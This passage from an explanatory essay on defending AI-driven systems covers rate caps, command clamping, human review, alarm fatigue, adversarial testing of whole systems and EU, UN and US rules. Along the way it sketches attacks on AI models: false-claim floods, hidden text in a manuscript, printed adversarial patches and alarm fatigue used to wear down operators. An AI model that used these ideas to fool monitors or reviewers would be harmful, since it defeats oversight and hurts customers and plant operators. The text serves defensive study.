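If claims then return to a normal 150 an hour, only 50 waiting claims can be cleared each hour under a cap of 200, so the backlog lasts four days. With a cap of 500, the backlog is smaller and clears in under nine hours. A company might reasonably accept the larger possible loss from the higher cap, or raise the cap temporarily after a sale.

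An attacker can also use the cap to harm other customers. If 5,000 false claims and 150 honest ones compete for 200 places at random, only about six honest customers an hour get a refund. Reserving places for customers with a long purchase history would protect most of the honest customers, as would limiting each account to one automatic refund. The limit won't deter fraud, though, if a new account costs $1 and earns $40.

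The company should cap the total amount paid as well as the number of refunds approved. If the attacker can raise the average false refund to 400 dollars, 200 approvals an hour cost 480,000 dollars in six hours. A slower attack of ten false refunds an hour, at 40 dollars each, may attract no attention, but the losses reach 1.2 million dollars after 125 days. Caps therefore work best with regular audits of a random sample of approved claims, which can find fraud that never causes a spike.

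Caps on quantity do little when one action can cause serious harm, such as opening the wrong valve. Limits on size can help there. Engineers often clamp a command to a permitted range:

permitted command = max(lowest, min(highest, proposed command))

If a pump controller's output calls for 140% of normal speed, a limit can hold the pump to 110%. The designer must choose a range that is safe for as long as an attack might last, because a command within the range can still overfill a tank if it continues for hours. When an action is hard to undo, a delay can be more useful than a limit. For example, a company that holds a payment for a day loses nothing if someone cancels it in time.

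### When a person has to approve

A company could instead require a person to approve every refund. If each review takes two minutes, one reviewer can handle 30 claims an hour, so 5,000 claims an hour would require 167 reviewers and 200 would require seven. A cap can make human review affordable. Without one, an attacker who floods the queue leaves reviewers only a few seconds for each claim.

People also tend to trust automated advice. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed more of the events it failed to flag, and some followed its wrong recommendations even though reliable instruments contradicted them. An attacker who fools a normally accurate model would create much the same situation, though the experiment didn't involve an attack.

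CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies, warns of similar effects in industrial plants. Operators who rely too much on AI may miss safety information that the AI does not detect, and may lose the skills they need to run the plant manually. The guide does not measure how often these problems occur. The loss of skills also matters for fallbacks, since a plant that switches to manual control needs people who can operate it.

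Too many false alarms can lead operators to ignore real ones. In 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, reported an estimate that 85% to 99% of hospital alarm signals required no clinical response, and warned that staff could become desensitised to them. CISA notes that false alarms distract plant operators and can lead to further mistakes, and advises comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real events. An attacker could exploit this by causing false alarms for several days, then attacking once operators had stopped responding.

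Even an attentive reviewer needs independent evidence. If a customer submits a fake photograph of a broken lamp, a reviewer who sees only the photograph may be misled by it, as the model was. A reviewer who can check whether the lamp has arrived back at the warehouse has a much better chance of detecting the fraud. In a control centre, operators may see the same false meter readings that misled the software. CISA therefore recommends training staff to compare AI output with other sources, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

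Some manipulations fool a model but not a person. Anyone looking at the photographs from the robot-arm experiments could see that a note beside a basket should not change the sorting rule. White text hidden in a manuscript is harder to catch, because a reviewer who reads the printed page won't see it. The approval screen should therefore show the reviewer what the model received, along with evidence the attacker can't control.

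Human approval is too slow for emergency braking, and the instructor's calls to the unconscious F-16 pilot had no effect. CISA advises caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. People can still set the limits in advance and decide when to return the system to normal operation.

### Testing the whole system

Standard attack tools can measure how easily a model misclassifies altered inputs, but they leave out much of what determines harm. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, criticise such tests for overlooking the system around the model and whether a particular attacker could carry out the attack. Their method uses a questionnaire about the system, one type of attacker, and the damage different failures would cause, then combines the answers with success rates from published attacks to rank the risks.

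Shapira and colleagues tried the method on six applications, including an email security system, and report that its rankings agreed closely with those of experts. That agreement doesn't show that the rankings predict real attacks, and published success rates often describe a model alone. An owner could use the rankings to decide what to test first but would still need to test the whole system.

Such a test should start with the harm. For the refund system, the outcome would be dollars lost and hours of delay for honest customers. For a car, it might be collisions, missed stop signs or arrivals at the wrong place. The test should then state the attacker's budget, such as 100 fake accounts, a printed sign or a meter reading that can change by 5%. The result to report is

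H(B) = the largest average harm from any attack that costs at most B

Testers can't try every attack, so they can only find a lower bound on H(B). They should still report this bound for several budgets, because a system that loses nothing to 100 fake accounts but collapses at 150 is very different from one whose losses rise gradually.

The test must run in a closed loop. A test on separate images would have overestimated the danger of the original stop-sign attacks and probably underestimated the danger of JackZebra. The run should include the monitor, the caps and any human reviewers. Testers also need runs without an attack to measure the harm the defences cause by themselves.

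The attacker in the test should know about the defence and have time to adapt to it, as in *The Attacker Moves Second*. But *AutoDojo* and Saleh and colleagues' traffic-signal study show that adaptive or well-informed attacks don't always do more damage than simple ones, so a good test includes both simple and sophisticated attacks and keeps the worst result. Testers should also try to trigger the fallback, and count the delays and accidents it causes.

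The number of runs limits what a good result can prove. If n independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

at the usual 95% confidence level, or roughly 3/n for large n. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure. Hobbs and colleagues describe a much stricter standard in commercial aviation, where regulators treat a failure as "extremely improbable" only at about one in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years for one aircraft, which is a strong argument for a monitor simple enough to verify mathematically. The formula also assumes that testers draw runs from the conditions the system will face, whereas an attacker looks for the worst ones.

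CISA advises running such tests first on separate equipment, then on more realistic systems that include real hardware, and only then in a working plant.

### What the law requires and what agencies advise

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct legal requirements on these attacks, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 15*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans.

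Under a separate rule, developers of systems that keep learning in use must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats these feedback loops as one cause of natural changes in data, separate from deliberate attacks. But an attacker can also use a loop to amplify a false signal, so developers have to consider the requirements on feedback loops and attacks together. Article 15 sets no maximum success rate for attacks and no minimum number of tests.

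These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. National Law Review lists critical infrastructure, employment, credit assessment and law enforcement among the Annex III uses. A music recommender or a refund system would normally fall outside them.

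Older systems get further exemptions. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the rules take effect. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private grid company that installs a high-risk system in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns it could therefore remain outside Article 15 indefinitely. The European Commission must write separate requirements for factory machinery, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

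Cars also come under separate EU law, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly. The main binding rule on vehicle cybersecurity is UN Regulation 155, which the EU has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024. Manufacturers must have a certified process for managing cybersecurity risks, and must assess and test each type of vehicle. The regulation's list of threats includes spoofed satellite messages and Sybil attacks that fake the presence of other vehicles. The regulation sets no limit on how often a printed patch may fool a car. It binds manufacturers only where a government has adopted it, and the United States has not.

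The CISA guide applies to power, water and other industrial systems in all the partner agencies' countries, but it is voluntary. Some of its advice is more specific than the law. It recommends that operators set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, limit how much AI can control equipment without human involvement, and send data out of the plant network without giving the AI system permanent access to that network. It also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

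The 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is also advisory. It gives developers and regulators common names for attacks and describes possible defences, but it doesn't certify any system as secure. Shapira and colleagues note that under NIST's guidelines, system owners decide which risks to address first.
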